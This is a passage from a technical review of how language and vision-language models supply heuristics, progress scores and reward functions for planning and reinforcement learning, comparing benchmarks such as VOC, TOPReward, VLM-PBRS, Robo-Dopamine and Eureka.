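W is the set of waiting passengers and R is the set of passengers in the lift. A waiting passenger has to board and leave, which takes two actions, while a riding passenger only has to leave. F is the set of floors, other than its current floor, where the lift still has to stop to collect someone or let someone out. Suppose the lift is at floor 1, one passenger is waiting at floor 2 to go to floor 3, and the lift can travel between any two floors in one action.

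| Situation | Waiting | Riding | Floors in F | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift at floor 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 and 3 | 4 |
| After moving to floor 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| After the passenger boards | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Two actions remain, going to floor 3 and letting the passenger out, so the estimate is exact here. In other cases the estimate can be too low. If one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3 and another from 3 to 2, h is 6 at the start, but the plan takes 7 actions because the lift has to visit one floor twice.

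To be consistent, h must never fall by more than 1 in one action, since each action costs 1. A move takes at most one floor out of F. When a passenger boards, leaving w waiting and r + 1 riding, the passenger terms change according to

2(w + 1) + r = 1 + [2w + (r + 1)],

so they fall by exactly 1. F stays the same, because the passenger boards at the lift's current floor, which F already leaves out. The argument for a passenger leaving the lift is similar.

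This proof goes through every possible action, so it needs a complete list of them, with the exact conditions and effects of each. Suppose the lift also had an action that let everyone on a floor board at once. With two passengers waiting at floor 2 to go to floor 3 and the lift at floor 1, h would be 6, but a plan of five actions would now exist. One overlooked action would therefore make the heuristic inadmissible. LeanPlan takes its list from the formal description of the domain. It also checks assumptions about each task, such as that the lift starts on at most one floor, and refuses to use the heuristic if a check fails. (One check exposed an error in a competition training task, which listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it.)

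There is no comparable list for a robot that sees a kitchen through a camera. Objects may slip, break or roll out of view. A vision-language model's score also comes from a large neural network instead of a short program whose cases a proof can examine. Even for a lift, the proof covers only the formal description, which may not match the real building.

The agent produced a heuristic and a valid proof in all 13 domains that Pereira and colleagues tried. With five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 tasks from a 2023 planning competition, while Scorpion solved 221. In three new domains, which the model could not have seen in public training data, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51. Much of LeanPlan's lead in the competition tasks came from the Spanner domain, where its heuristic detects when too few spanners remain. LeanPlan solved 72 tasks there and Scorpion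 solved 30. Without Spanner, the totals were 209 and 191. Scorpion did better in four of the ten competition domains, including the lift domain, where it solved 40 tasks and LeanPlan solved 37.

The eight domains that Corrêa and colleagues used are among these ten. LeanPlan solved 227 of the 720 tasks in those eight domains, while greedy search with R1's heuristics solved 373. The models and time limits differed, but much of the gap is probably because LeanPlan had to prove that no shorter plan existed and greedy search did not. In the lift domain, greedy search solved all 90 tasks, with plans of up to 1,500 steps. In Floortile, however, LeanPlan solved 20 tasks and greedy search solved 4.

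Neural networks can learn heuristics that are nearly admissible. Pereira and colleagues cite *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2025), which gives statistical bounds on how well such heuristics carry over to new states. These heuristics can still overestimate, and because a search visits so many states, even a low error rate can leave many overestimates. If 0.1% of ten million states have estimates that are too high, that is 10,000 states. In the four-state graph, one overestimate on the best route was enough to mislead A*.

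A proof like LeanPlan's could also help a learning agent. R-max with shaping keeps its guarantee only if no potential is below the true value, and an admissible heuristic meets this condition once a developer has adjusted it for discounting. So in a task with formal rules, a language model can supply a potential that provably meets the condition.

### Scoring a model against the order of video frames

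Nobody can compute the exact distance to the goal for a robot folding a towel. Ma and colleagues therefore introduced *value-order correlation* (VOC) together with Generative Value Learning (GVL), their method of having a model score shuffled frames. They assume that in an expert's video, each frame is closer to completion than the one before. VOC measures how well the order of the scores matches the order of the frames in time. For n frames with no tied scores,

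VOC = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a frame's position in the video and its position when the frames are sorted by score. If a model gives five frames the scores 10, 30, 20, 60 and 100, the second and third frames are each one place out. Σd² is then 2, and VOC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A perfect match gives 1, a complete reversal −1, and random scores about 0.

Ma and colleagues also use VOC to judge the videos themselves. If the model is trusted, a low VOC suggests a poor video, such as one where the robot repeats failed attempts or the object isn't visible. A researcher therefore has to know that the video is good before blaming a low VOC on the model.

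A model can also make a serious mistake and still have a high VOC. For example, it might order a 30-frame video perfectly except that it gives frame 15 the highest score. Frame 15 is then 15 places out and each later frame is one place out, so Σd² is 240 and VOC is still 0.947. An agent that received this score as reward would do best to stop halfway.

### Results on successful demonstrations

*TOPReward* gets much higher correlations than GVL from the same open model. It shows the model the video up to a given moment, along with a statement that the robot completes the task, and uses the log-probability the model assigns to the answer "True" as the progress estimate. The model doesn't have to write a number for each frame, which small models do badly. The table gives average VOC on two collections of robot videos. Open X-Embodiment combines data from many laboratories, and the ManiRewardBench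 figures come from 497 successful attempts at 113 tasks. Robometer is a model trained to judge robot videos.

| Method | Model | Open X-Embodiment | ManiRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.218 | 0.316 |
| GVL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.572 | not reported |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.874 | 0.942 |
| TOPReward | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.430 | not reported |
| Robometer | own 4B model | 0.838 | 0.858 |

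How a developer questions a model can matter more than which model they use. Changing the method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on ManiRewardBench from 0.316 to 0.942, while a Qwen model four times as large scored 0.864 with TOPReward. Gemini did worse with TOPReward than with GVL, possibly because its interface forces a chat format, which also lowered the open models' scores.

*TOPReward* reports an average error of 0.126 on a scale from 0 to 1 for its best ManiRewardBench result, but this figure can't be assumed to hold for a learning agent. Before the comparison, the program rescales each video's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This is reasonable for videos known to end in success, but it would also give a 1 to the highest-scoring moment of a failed attempt. The rescaling also requires the whole video, so an agent could not receive these scores while acting.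 It would have to use the raw log-probabilities, whose scale differs from task to task.

Some tests measure the size of the error without rescaling. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* introduces R²VLM, a model that processes a few seconds of video at a time and keeps a written list of completed and remaining steps. Its developers define progress as the share of steps completed, not time elapsed. In ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks, R²VLM's estimates were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18.4 for GPT-5, both general models from 2025. In Ego4D, a set of real first-person videos, the errors were 19.3 points for R²VLM, 28.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.0 for GPT-5.

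The real videos were much harder, even though the developers had trained R²VLM on others from the same collection. R²VLM named the right step 32% of the time, compared with 92% in ALFRED. An estimator that always answered 50% would be off by about 25 points if true progress were spread evenly, so the general models did little or no better than that.

Errors in the *change* in score matter more for guidance, because shaping and many progress rewards are based on that change. These errors averaged 2.2 points in ALFRED and 3.9 in Ego4D for R²VLM, and 15.5 and 15.9 for GPT-5. The developers cut a typical video into nine to eleven pieces, so true progress rises by about 10 points per piece. A model whose score never changed would therefore be off by about 10 points, which is less than GPT-5's error.

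### Wrong instructions, failed attempts and reversed images

An agent often fails during training, so a developer also needs to know how the score behaves when the robot does something other than the instructed task. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, tested this with videos of simulated scenes that each contain two objects. In every video, the robot moves one object correctly and its gripper never approaches the other. They scored each of 500 videos twice, once with the correct instruction and once with an instruction to move the other object.

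They report two measures besides VOC. One is the share of the video during which the score does *not* rise under the wrong instruction. The other is the average final score under the right instruction minus the average peak score under the wrong one. Both would ideally be 1.

| System | VOC, right instruction | Share without a false rise | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARS, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.995 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
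| Robometer | 0.983 | 0.240 | 0.366 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.945 | 0.383 | 0.756 |
| R²VLM | 0.916 | 0.184 | −0.050 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.902 | 0.361 | 0.266 |
| LRM | 0.828 | 0.893 | 0.373 |
| GVL-style prompt, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.637 | 0.900 | 0.354 |

Robometer ordered the frames almost perfectly under the right instruction, but its score also rose during 76% of the video when the robot was moving the wrong object. R²VLM's peak score for the wrong object was slightly higher on average than its final score for the right one. Its developers had trained it with misleading task descriptions to prevent this kind of mistake. Those descriptions matched the early steps of a household task and diverged later, so they did not prepare it for a tabletop scene where the robot handles the wrong object from the start.

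The GVL-style prompt had the lowest VOC in the table and one of the best results for avoiding false rises. A good result on false rises doesn't by itself show that the estimates are accurate, since a score that never changes would get a perfect 1. The last column would reveal such a score, because its gap would be 0.

ARS, which did best on all three measures, has one model propose a timeline of events and another check it against selected frames before assigning any scores. With the same Qwen model, the gap was 0.354 using a single prompt and 0.904 using ARS. Its developers also built the benchmark, so a test by others would be stronger evidence. ARS can use later frames to decide whether an earlier grasp succeeded, so in its present form it is suitable for grading recorded attempts but not for rewarding a robot as it acts.

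A separate test is how accurately a model scores failed attempts at the right task. In *SRPO*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled 700 successful and 300 failed attempts and estimated progress by comparing videos in the internal representation of V-JEPA 2. This model is trained to predict video and is not a language model, but the test applies to any progress score. They report a rank correlation of 0.998 between estimated progress and time. However, they computed it only on the successes, which they had chosen because the robot moved steadily toward the goal.

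For the failures, the researchers measured how far the distribution of scores differed from that of the successes. ImageBind, a general-purpose image model, had a rank correlation of 0.957 on the successes, while a crude comparison of pixels had 0.125. Yet the pixel comparison separated successes from failures better than ImageBind on one of three measures, by 0.548 to 0.408, though ImageBind did better on the other two. V-JEPA 2 did best on every measure, so a method can have a high correlation on successes and also separate them well from failures, but the first doesn't guarantee the second.

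Another useful test is to show a model the same images in reverse order. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Progressive Training Strategy for Embodied Vision-Language Models to Mitigate Spatio-Temporal Hallucinations*, showed models two images from a robot video and asked which was closer to completion. A model trained only on the correct answers was right 80.3% of the time when the later image came second, but only 9.9% of the time when it came first. It had mostly learned to pick the second image. Testing it only on images in their natural order would have made it look fairly accurate, but its average over both orders was 45%, worse than guessing.

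Training the model to describe the objects' positions before answering largely fixed this, with accuracy of 83.8% in the natural order and 90.3% in reverse. The problem matters for learning agents because they often undo their own progress. A model that favours whichever image comes last would rate a robot as making progress both when it opened a drawer and when it closed it.

Yang and colleagues also found that models do worse when the two images are close together in time. At the smallest gap they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 71% of the time and people were right 97% of the time. At the largest gaps, both reached 100%, but GPT-4o improved only from 71% to 79%. Guidance at every step depends on comparing states that are close together, where models are least accurate, so a developer may get more reliable guidance by scoring states further apart, though the feedback would be less frequent.

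### Perfect order with wrong values

VOC uses only the order of the scores, so it can't show whether an estimate is admissible or consistent. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a developer converts the score into a remaining distance, h = 20 × (1 − score). If the score rises evenly but reaches only 0.8 at the goal, h is too high to be admissible at every state after the start, and it is still 4 at the goal. If the score instead jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 in one step, h falls from 14 to 2, but a consistent estimate can fall by at most 1 per step. VOC is 1 in both cases, as long as the score keeps rising.

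VOC may not be the right measure for speed, even though rank order was enough to predict when greedy search works well. A search program has to choose between states on different routes, including routes that lead nowhere, but the video benchmark compares only frames from the same successful attempt. A model could order the frames of every video correctly and still prefer a dead end to the correct route. *TOPReward* also reports a Kendall's τ of 0.858 on ManiRewardBench, which is far above the threshold of about 0.4 that Wilt and Ruml found using the same measure, but the two figures aren't comparable because they describe different sets of states.

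The decoy D in the earlier example is such a dead end. A video of the successful route has a VOC of 1 but never shows D. When the developer added raw scores to the task reward, D's misleading score meant that the best policy was never to finish the task. Tests with wrong instructions and failed attempts cover some states like D, but only those that a researcher thought of or an earlier robot happened to reach. An agent in training may find others that are not in any of the recorded videos.

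## Experiments that add a model's score to a trusted task reward

If developers keep the task reward and add the discounted change in a score, errors in the score should slow learning but not change the goal. A fair test of this needs a task reward from a reliable source, such as a simulator, and results measured on that reward. To show that any improvement comes from the model's knowledge, the test must also include a comparison with shaping that lacks this knowledge. Several studies call their methods potential-based, but few meet even the first condition.

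### Learning a potential from pairs of images

VLM-PBRS, from Müller and Kudenko's June 2026 paper, comes closest. PBRS stands for potential-based reward shaping. A simulated robot arm first explores for 10,000 steps without guidance while the program saves camera images. The program then does the following every 4,000 steps.

1. It draws 20 random pairs from all the images so far and asks a vision-language model which image in each pair is closer to the goal. The prompt has the model describe what the images share and how they differ before it chooses.
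2. It trains the scoring network further on these answers.
3. It recomputes the shaping bonus of every stored step with the updated network.
4. It lets the agent continue training and collecting images.

A million-step run uses about 5,000 answers. Step 3 recomputes both terms of each bonus with the same network, so the bonus is always valid shaping for the current potential. This potential stays below 0.9.

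The models were small enough to run on one graphics card. Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, judged four Meta-World tasks (opening a door, a window and a drawer, and pressing a button). Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, judged three tasks in a more cluttered simulated kitchen (opening a microwave, flipping a light switch and turning a burner knob). The task reward was 1 on every step when the object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise. Episodes lasted a fixed 500 steps in Meta-World and 280 in the kitchen, so a score left on the final state could add at most 0.006 to the discounted return in Meta-World and 0.054 in the kitchen. An agent that reached the goal after 50 steps and stayed there would collect more than 50 in discounted task reward.

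Müller and Kudenko ran each method five times per task and measured the discounted task return. Shaping did better than the task reward alone in all seven tasks, though only slightly for the door and the drawer. In the button and window tasks, agents came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps, and in the button task they learned faster than with a human-designed reward. Learning was slower and less reliable in the kitchen.

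Müller and Kudenko also added the learned score to the task reward, following the older method RL-VLM-F. This helped about as much as shaping in the window and microwave tasks, but interfered with learning in the button, burner and light-switch tasks. They attribute the failures to wrong incentives. The added score could change which behavior earns the most reward, but only if the score had a large error. Their settings list the same squashing function for both methods, which would keep the raw score between 0 and 1. An agent at the goal then gets at least 1 per step, and an agent anywhere else gets at most 1. Suppose a near miss scores 0.9, the goal scores 0.5, and the states in between score 0. Staying at the near miss returns about 90, but moving to the goal returns more if it takes 50 steps or fewer. Some of the failures may therefore be due to slow or unfinished learning. Calculating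 the return of a good run under the altered reward would have helped to distinguish these failures from ones caused by wrong incentives.

Two features of the experiment make the size of the gains uncertain. First, an agent without model guidance usually either found the goal by chance and then learned quickly, or earned nothing, so its average return largely depends on how many of the five runs found the goal. If each run had an even chance of success, about 19% of five-run sets would contain at most one success. Second, the agents with model guidance learned from only their latest 200,000 steps, while the others learned from up to a million. No agent had discarded anything before step 200,000, so this difference in memory cannot explain the early gains in the button and window tasks, but it might explain some later ones.

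### How labels close to chance can still help

To check the labels, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from expert runs and had the model compare each image with itself and with every other image in both orders. Always choosing the same position would be right in 49.5% of these 10,000 comparisons, because neither position is correct in the 100 that compare an image with itself.

| Task | Correct labels | Labels choosing the second image |
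|---|---|---|
| Press button | 59.4% | 81% |
| Open window | 54.7% | 94% |
| Open drawer | 47.7% | 93% |
| Open door | 48.5% | 89% |
| Open microwave | 75.3% | 40% |
| Turn burner knob | 70.2% | 41% |
| Flip light switch | 60.4% | 56% |

Ovis2 strongly tended to choose the second image, but this bias does limited harm. When the model chooses the second image in both orders of a pair, its two answers contradict each other, and the network fits them best by giving both images the same score. The potential therefore depends mainly on pairs for which the model chooses the same image in both orders.

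In the window task, the model chose the first image only 639 times, so it can have stuck to one image in at most 639 of the 4,950 distinct pairs. For the overall accuracy to be 54.7%, it must have been right in about 90% of these. The same calculation gives at least 76% for the button task, but only about 30% for the drawer. An accuracy close to chance can thus hide a few good judgments or a few bad ones. (Images from expert runs are also a limited guide to training, where most early images show failed attempts.)

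### Shaping with labels that are always wrong

Müller and Kudenko also tested the effect of deliberate errors, in the door task only, with 20 runs per setting. They replaced the vision-language model with a program that had access to the true positions. It chose the image with the door closer to its goal or, if the door hadn't moved, the image with the gripper closer to the handle. The program then reversed a set share of its choices at random.

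Agents learned faster as the labels became more accurate, with a clear gain from 60% accuracy upward. When most labels were wrong, agents did worse early in training than agents trained without shaping. But they still went on to learn the task, even when every label was wrong and the potential therefore favoured moving away from the handle. This is good evidence that a misleading potential need not prevent an agent from learning the original task. The experiment doesn't include a test of adding the same reversed score directly to the reward, which would have been a useful comparison.

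More surprisingly, the agents with always-wrong labels ended above the unshaped baseline. The labels could not have guided them to the goal, so something else must have helped. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping may improve exploration even when it points the wrong way. A positive potential acts like an optimistic starting estimate, as Wiewiora showed, which may have encouraged the agents to try new actions. The smaller memory may also have helped. Training agents with a constant potential, or with the task reward alone and the same memory, would have tested these explanations.

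Part of the gain in the seven main tasks may therefore not come from the model's knowledge. This is most likely for the door and drawer tasks, where the gains were small and the labels were no better than chance. Comparing agents given right and wrong labels shows what the labels contribute better than comparing shaped and unshaped agents does, and in the door task there was a clear gap between agents given right and wrong labels.

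Collecting five labels per batch gave the worst results in all four Meta-World tasks, while 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results. A training method designed to tolerate wrong labels didn't help, perhaps because the model's main error was systematic and already cancelled out.

### When the model also decides whether the task is finished

Robo-Dopamine (Tan et al., December 2025) uses the correct shaping formula, but its only reward for success comes when the model's own score reaches 0.95.

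To build the score, people divided each task into subtasks by marking key moments in videos of robots and humans, and each subtask counted for an equal share of the progress. A vision-language model learned from 35 million comparisons drawn from about 3,400 hours of video. Given images of the start, the goal and two other moments from several cameras, it predicts a "hop" from one of those two moments to the other. A forward hop is the share of the *remaining* progress that the robot has covered, so going from 0.6 to 0.7 is a hop of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. A backward hop is the share of the progress *so far* that it has lost, so falling from 0.6 to 0.45 is a hop of −0.25. Accumulating hops this way keeps the score between 0 and 1.

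Errors can still build up over many hops, so the program makes two more estimates by comparing the current scene directly with the start and with the goal, then averages all three. For a new task, the developers first fine-tune the model on one human demonstration.

An optional filter guards against false scores in unfamiliar states. It assumes that the estimate from the start, F, and the estimate from the goal, B, tend to disagree there. With M as their average, the filter computes

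D = |B − F| / M  and  w = exp(−αD²),

and multiplies each update of the score by w. Tan and colleagues list α = 20 for their simulated tasks. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 then give w = 0.52, while 0.4 and 0.8 give about 0.0001, which leaves the score almost unchanged. The filter can't catch a false rise on which both estimates agree, and they come from the same network. It can also block a real fall. If a robot with a score of 0.8 drops its object in an unfamiliar place, the score may stay at 0.8. The published ablations, which remove one component at a time, do not include the filter.

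Because each score depends on the previous one, the same scene can have different scores in different runs. This breaks the basic theorem's assumption of one score per state. As with scores that change during training, the shaping terms still cancel if the score computed on arriving at a state is reused on leaving it. Every run starts with a score of 0, so the shaping adds nothing to the run's total reward except any score left at the end, which the published formula doesn't remove. The dependence on history can still slow learning, since a value network that receives only the current images must fit several shaped values for one scene. It also affects the goal itself, because the same arrangement of objects may count as success in one run and not in another.

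The results are success rates, not task returns. In ten simulated tasks, the final rate was 81.0% with shaping and 79.9% with only a reward for success, but shaping reduced the number of attempts needed from 560 to 395. In eight tasks on real robots, success rose from 68.0% to 95.2%, and attempts fell from 183 to 150. The abstract reports 95% success within about 150 attempts, or an hour of robot time, but the results table counts the attempts needed to reach 80% of the *final* rate, which would be about 76% success. The robots also started with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person corrected unsafe actions during training. The comparison method had similar help, so this doesn't explain the gap between the methods, but it partly explains why so few attempts were enough.

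In an ablation on three real tasks, removing the "policy-invariant" shaping cut success from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robots stalled in states that were nearly good enough. The stalling suggests that these robots instead received the plain change in score, without the discount factor. It is unclear from the description of the test whether they still received the reward for success, so the drop could come from the missing discount factor, a missing success reward, or both.

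Skipping the fine-tuning on a demonstration reduced success to 63.2%, and using only one of the three estimates reduced it to between 62.5% and 70.0%. A less accurate score matters more here than in VLM-PBRS, because it can change what counts as success as well as how fast the robot learns. The model correctly classified 92.8% of 180 recorded attempts as success, partial success or failure. That test used a different rule from the 0.95 threshold, so it doesn't give the error rate of the reward that the robots received.

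### Shaping that deliberately leaves some of the score behind

In *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, October 2026), the agents are language models that act through text in two simulators, ALFWorld for household tasks and ScienceWorld for school science. The trusted reward comes from the simulator, which gives a reward of 10 for success at the end of an episode and 0 otherwise.

For each task, a model reads the instructions and one successful expert run, then writes four to ten intermediate milestones with values between 0 and 1. For washing a cup, finding the cup might be worth 0.1, picking it up 0.25 and reaching the sink 0.4. During training, another copy of the model judges which milestone the agent has reached, without seeing the expert run, and that milestone's value becomes the potential. When checked against the simulators' own measures of progress, this copy chose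 the right milestone 87% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld.

The shaping bonus uses γ = 0.99, but the program adds up the rewards with a smaller discount factor, β = 0.9405. The potentials therefore no longer cancel. Part of each later score remains in the return:

0.0495 × [Φ(x₁) + βΦ(x₂) + β²Φ(x₃) + …],

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the situations after each action. Zhao and colleagues chose this to favour early progress and discourage temporary setbacks, and they acknowledge that it isn't the classical policy-invariant form.

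The large reward for success limits how much this can distort the goal. Episodes last at most 30 actions. Measured from the start of an episode, the scores can add at most 0.86 to the return, even if they are always 1, while success on the last possible action adds 1.7. An agent that is sure to succeed therefore cannot gain by stalling. Waiting can be better if trying to finish might fail. An agent with a score of 0.9 and 30 actions left might have to choose between waiting and a single attempt that either succeeds or ends the episode at once with a score of 0. Compared with that failure, waiting is worth about 0.77 more and the attempt is worth about 11 times its chance of success more, so waiting is better only if that chance is below 7%.

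The same arithmetic limits the damage from false high scores. The prompt tells the model not to credit progress that hasn't happened yet, and the milestones restrict its scores to a few fixed values, but Zhao and colleagues describe no further filter. A failed episode keeps its last score even if it is wrong, and that score is worth at most a tenth as much as success.

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with GRPO, which trains a model on several attempts at the same task and rewards those that turn out better than the others. Over three runs each, success rates were higher with the potentials for all three agents in both environments, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points and by 5.1 on average. The gains in all six comparisons are encouraging, but the ALFWorld test has only 134 games, so a single measurement near 60% has a standard error of about 4 points.

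The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the score. GRPO gave every action in an attempt the same credit, while the new method credited each action separately. That change might have helped even with all the potentials set to 0. The milestones also contained information from an expert run, which the comparison agents never received.

### Shaping terms without a task reward

Potential-based shaping needs a task reward to preserve. Without one, and with final scores set to 0, every run from s₀ has a total reward of −Φ(s₀), so all policies are optimal and the agent has nothing to learn. If an agent does learn from changes in score alone, the reward must depart from the shaping formula, or the learning algorithm must respond to the immediate bonuses without fully counting the later losses.

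This settles a disagreement about an earlier method. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, asked a language model to rank pairs of successive states and fitted a score σ to the answers. They paid the agent

σ(sₜ) − σ(sₜ₋₁),

with no task reward and no discount factor, and in most tasks subtracted a constant penalty for each step. They call this a potential-based reward. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, keeps the name while arguing for rewards that need nothing from the environment. Müller and Kudenko say instead that the method departs from potential-based shaping and can learn suboptimal policies. The formula shows that they are right. The model's score defines the task, so this is a direct progress reward.

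The method offers some protection when the model is uncertain. If the model prefers one state over another in three out of four answers, the best-fitting difference in score is ln 3, or about 1.1. If its answers are evenly split, the difference is 0 and the agent receives no misleading reward. But a model that makes the same mistake every time still produces a large reward for the wrong step.

Fitting a score also averages out some errors. In a simple grid world, the model Mixtral ranked 76% of pairs correctly, while the score fitted to its answers ordered 89% correctly. In two harder grids with locked doors, Mixtral and a small Llama-3 model were right only 54% to 65% of the time, and agents failed to learn both when the reward was the score and when it was the change in score. These agents had no other reward to correct the model's errors, whereas the VLM-PBRS agents with always-wrong labels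 could still learn from the task reward.

In *ProgAgent* (March 2026), Tan, Adineera and Kim include the discount factor but also use the shaping term as the whole reward. They say the formula guarantees policy invariance, but there is no task reward for it to preserve. The total reward can differ between runs only if the final state keeps its score, which adds at most 0.13 after 200 steps with γ = 0.99.

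Their score comes from a network trained on expert videos, not from a general vision-language model. The network takes the first, current and goal images and predicts what fraction of the task the robot has completed. To prevent false high scores, they also train it on images from the robot's own attempts, with a target of 0 and high uncertainty. This "push-back" lowers the scores of unfamiliar scenes, but it also lowers the scores for real progress, so the developers have to balance it against training on the expert videos.

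ProgAgent learned three simulated robot tasks in sequence, with success rates of 98.8%, 73.5% and 72.6%. The best competing method on each task reached 98.5%, 72.8% and 72.4%, and these differences are well within the reported error margins. Removing the push-back substantially reduced success on the last task, which suggests that false high scores were a real problem. The abstract mentions trials on real robots, but all the reported experiments are simulated.

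### Plans and first guesses in 2024

Some earlier methods used a plan for guidance. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) asked language models to plan simple game tasks and kept the task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. In small grid worlds, the plan listed individual moves, and the potential gave the agent credit for making them in the planned states. In larger games, the plan listed subgoals, such as picking up a key, and the potential counted how many the agent had achieved.

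Their general description leaves out the discount factor, but the grid experiments use a "look-back" bonus that includes it:

Φ(sₜ,aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)/γ.

From any point in a run, the amount left after cancellation depends on the previous action, which the agent can no longer change. The agent therefore doesn't have to add the score back before choosing an action, as it does with the advice about actions described earlier.

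On their own, the language models produced a valid list of moves in only two of 12 combinations of model and grid. Bhambri and colleagues therefore added a program that used the rules to reject impossible moves until the model proposed a legal one. The complete lists made this way sped up learning most in a grid with a key and a door, less in one with lava, and not at all in an empty room. Incomplete lists didn't help, but in the larger games a plan with just one of four or five subgoals did. Because the program supplied knowledge of the rules, the gains from complete lists don't show what a language model can do by itself.

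*From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (Wu, 2024) leaves the reward unchanged and uses the model's guesses as early value estimates. GPT-4o writes code that assigns positive values to helpful actions and negative values to unhelpful ones, and the agent's value network trains on these values after 5,000 steps of exploration. Wu argues that later experience corrects any errors. As with low starting estimates in Q-learning, this works only if the agent explores enough.

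Wu reports an average improvement of 16.87% over the best competing method in each of 20 tasks, and 253.80% over rewards written by language models. The method also trains the agent's policy directly toward the recommended actions, and it starts 20 agents but drops the 10 that do worse early on. Both could have contributed to the improvement. Keeping the better half raises the average even if the guidance has no effect, as long as early results predict later ones.

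### What the studies compared the model with

A model's score may speed up learning, but a simple formula might work just as well. In a simulator, for example, a developer can easily use the distance from the gripper to the handle as a potential. None of these studies reports comparing the model's score with such a hand-written potential, though two used correct information from the simulator to label or rank states.

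| Study | Independent task reward in training | Result measured | Closest comparison without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Kudenko | Yes | Discounted task return | Potential learned from true distances, in one task |
| Tan and colleagues, Robo-Dopamine | No | Success rate | Reward for success only |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Success rate | Reward for success only |
| Lin and colleagues | No | Return | Score learned from true rankings, in grid worlds |
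| Tan, Adineera and Kim | No | Success rate and evaluation reward | Other learning methods |
| Bhambri and colleagues | Yes | Return per episode | Task reward only |
| Wu | Yes | Performance relative to other methods | Other learning methods |

Zhao and colleagues graded their model against a planner's remaining distance in ALFWorld and the game's own partial score in ScienceWorld. They could also have trained with these measures as potentials, which would have shown directly how much of the possible gain the model's judgments captured.

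Lin and colleagues' grid-world experiments give a partial answer, although they used a direct progress reward. GPT-4 ranked at least 98% of pairs correctly, and rewarding the agent for the change in its score produced the fastest learning and highest final reward of the methods they compared, as did using a score learned from true rankings. A model this accurate can apparently replace a hand-written measure of progress, but such a measure is also easy to write for a small grid.

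## Experiments in which the model supplies the reward itself

When no reward for success is available, or a developer chooses not to train on it, a language model can supply the whole reward. It can write a program that computes the reward from a simulator's variables, or it can judge what the agent has done so far. An error in the program or the judgment can change the task the agent is trained to do. Some developers limit this risk by measuring true success after training and discarding the rewards that produced poor policies.

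### How Eureka writes and revises a reward program

Text2Reward, an early system of this kind, gives a model a task description and the simulator's source code, from which the model writes a reward program. A person then comments on the results so that the model can improve the program, as Cardenoso and Caarls explain in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025). *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated this feedback.

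1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the code that defines the simulator's variables, and writes 16 reward programs.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each program that runs.
3. The benchmark's own measure of the task, F, grades each policy. In the two-handed tasks, F is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, along with a summary of how F and each term of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 revised programs.

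One search has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, which comes to 400 programs.

In one of Eureka's published examples, a robot hand has to turn an object. The first program added the distance from the fingertips to the object to the reward, which rewarded the hand for staying away. The revision replaced this with a term that shrinks with distance. It also added a penalty for spinning the object at speeds v above 0.5, proportional to exp(−5(v − 0.5)). This factor falls from 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.0006 at a speed of 2, so the penalty almost disappears when the object spins fast. Eureka can tolerate mistakes like this because F is computed from what the trained policy does, not from the code.

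Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, and matched or beat them on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. When GPT-4 saw only the task score F, without the summary of separate reward terms, the average score on the other nine tasks, relative to the experts' rewards, fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 programs also did better than one round of 32, so revision helped more than extra first attempts.

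The comparison with experts favours Eureka in one respect, because F scored up to 80 programs in each search, while each task had only one expert reward. The experts also had an advantage, because the learning algorithm's settings were tuned for their rewards. For every method, the reported scores use the best of ten checkpoints from each training run, so they are higher than the final policy would be expected to score.

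### What choosing by true success can catch

If a reward program teaches an agent to hold a drawer nine-tenths open, the policy gets an F of 0 and the search discards the program. Selection therefore removes many rewards that would distort the goal. But it can test a reward with only one learning algorithm and one length of training, so a program may pass because training stopped before the agent found the program's flaw. F can also miss part of what people want. In one experiment, a person gave Eureka written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. Most of 20 viewers preferred the resulting slower gait to the one produced by Eureka's original best reward.

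Cardenoso and Caarls tested what happens without F. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a model also writes the measures used to choose between reward programs. It proposes a measure of good performance, turns it into code, and writes a second program that ranks the candidates. Three such judges, written independently, vote on the best of eight reward programs, over five rounds. The model was GPT-4.1 nano, which is small and cheap.

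LEARN-Opt and Eureka each ran ten times on five tasks: balancing a pole, hovering a quadcopter, making an ant-like robot run, making a humanoid run, and opening a cabinet. Each run's final reward was used to train five policies, which were graded with hand-written measures such as forward speed. On average, each system's runs did worse than the simulator's default reward in every task. LEARN-Opt's best run of ten beat the default in the pole, ant and cabinet tasks.

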